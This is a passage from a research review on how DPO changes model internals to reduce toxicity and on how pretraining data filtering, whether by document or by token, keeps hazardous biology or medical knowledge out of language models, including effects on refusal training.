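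Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a study of four models. In each original model, they set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO and left the rest unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by quieting the toxic neurons, changing only those should have been enough to reproduce its effect.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Original, with 256 toxic neurons changed | Original, with four neuron groups changed |
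|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. About half of these neurons increased toxicity, but the others outweighed them. The four groups in the last column contain all the neurons that reduced toxicity, including many that promote the opposite of toxic language. Changing these groups reproduced DPO's effect in two models and came close in the other two.

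The revision changes the account of where DPO acts, but it doesn't suggest that DPO removes anything, since Yang and colleagues also found the value vectors almost unchanged. Both studies measured only toxic language, and DPO could affect a model's factual knowledge differently.

### Knowledge that filtering keeps out

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest evidence that a developer can keep facts out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version deleted all of them, while another used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

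The team tested for the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related facts that are not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and there the filtered models scored no better than chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but still got more questions right, by knowledge or by guessing, than models treated with the best suppression methods after pretraining.

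Filtering caused no detectable drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. It was also much harder to retrain the dangerous knowledge into the filtered models than into models whose developers had suppressed it afterwards. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect against a user who already has a document containing it.

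O'Brien and colleagues replaced accurate texts on the removed subject with deliberately false ones, expecting to confuse the model further. The false texts gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training on them often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling material on the subject helped the models guess. So rewriting a page to explain a harm may be good for teaching behaviour, but it is a poor way to keep a model from learning about the subject.

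Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed less text and got a stronger effect. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a safe proxy for removing a dangerous subject while keeping a related harmless one. Their classifier marked individual tokens, so an article about hydroponic farming could lose its mention of salmonella and keep the rest. They either left the marked tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

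With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents deleted instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text.

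### Refusing a subject the model never learned

These filtered models should have been hard to train as assistants if a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse consumers' health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with blank markers refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with the medical tokens as input but not as prediction targets refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did poorly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The benefit therefore depends on how the developer filters, and a model that lacks medical knowledge won't necessarily refuse well.

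Rathi and Radford think the task was easy because the model only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. A model can't recognise toxicity this way, because filtered pretraining text still contains nearly all the words that appear in abuse, just not in abusive combinations. This would explain why the models that Longpre and colleagues pretrained without toxic documents were worse at recognising toxicity.

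The explanation also predicts a weakness, which appeared in the experiments. Linear probes on the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer probably could not train such a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other. This may be why knowledge of the subject seemed to help with token inoculation, where the models had to draw a distinction within virology.

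### Harmful manner and dangerous information

The results make more sense if we separate harmful manner from dangerous information. Insults, contempt and a readiness to go along with anything require only ordinary language and no special facts, so a developer can't remove what makes them possible without removing the language itself. A model may therefore need to be trained on examples to recognise them, as the gains from toxic pretraining text suggest. A synthesis route, by contrast, is precise information that appears in few documents, and a model that has never read it can't infer it from tone.

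O'Brien and colleagues speculate that much the same division, between propensities and knowledge, could reconcile their results with those of Maini and colleagues and the 4chan experiment. They also tested Maini and colleagues' filtered models and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. No experiment has yet compared filtering out manner with filtering out information in the same corpus, so differences in models and tests could explain some of the contrast.

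Many flagged responses are a matter of manner even when they look like information. A model needs to learn that this request doesn't justify giving the password-reset steps. To refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe, it only has to recognise the question. Rathi and Radford's refusal training paired health questions with one-sentence refusals and included no medical answers, which is the same as deleting the harmful response and keeping the prompt.

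### What remains untested in fine-tuning

All the evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model comes from pretraining. Removing a response from a fine-tuning set leaves earlier knowledge in place, and Lee and colleagues' result suggests that penalising the response does too. For knowledge the model already has, choosing between the two therefore probably affects only the model's outputs.

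Whether to keep or remove a flagged response could matter more when it contains something new, such as a leaked password, an unpublished software flaw or a hazardous detail that was filtered out of the pretraining data, because the negative example might then be the model's only source for it. Roger's experiment is the closest test, but it used a very small model, 60 repetitions of each password, and a third phase that taught the model to write most of the passwords.

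A more realistic test would put invented facts into harmful responses, pair each response with a refusal, and run ordinary DPO for one to three passes on a model with several billion parameters. Other copies of the model would train on only the refusals or on none of this data. Researchers could then test every copy on the facts with multiple-choice questions, using prompts unlike those in training, and look for answers whose probabilities are suspiciously low or high.
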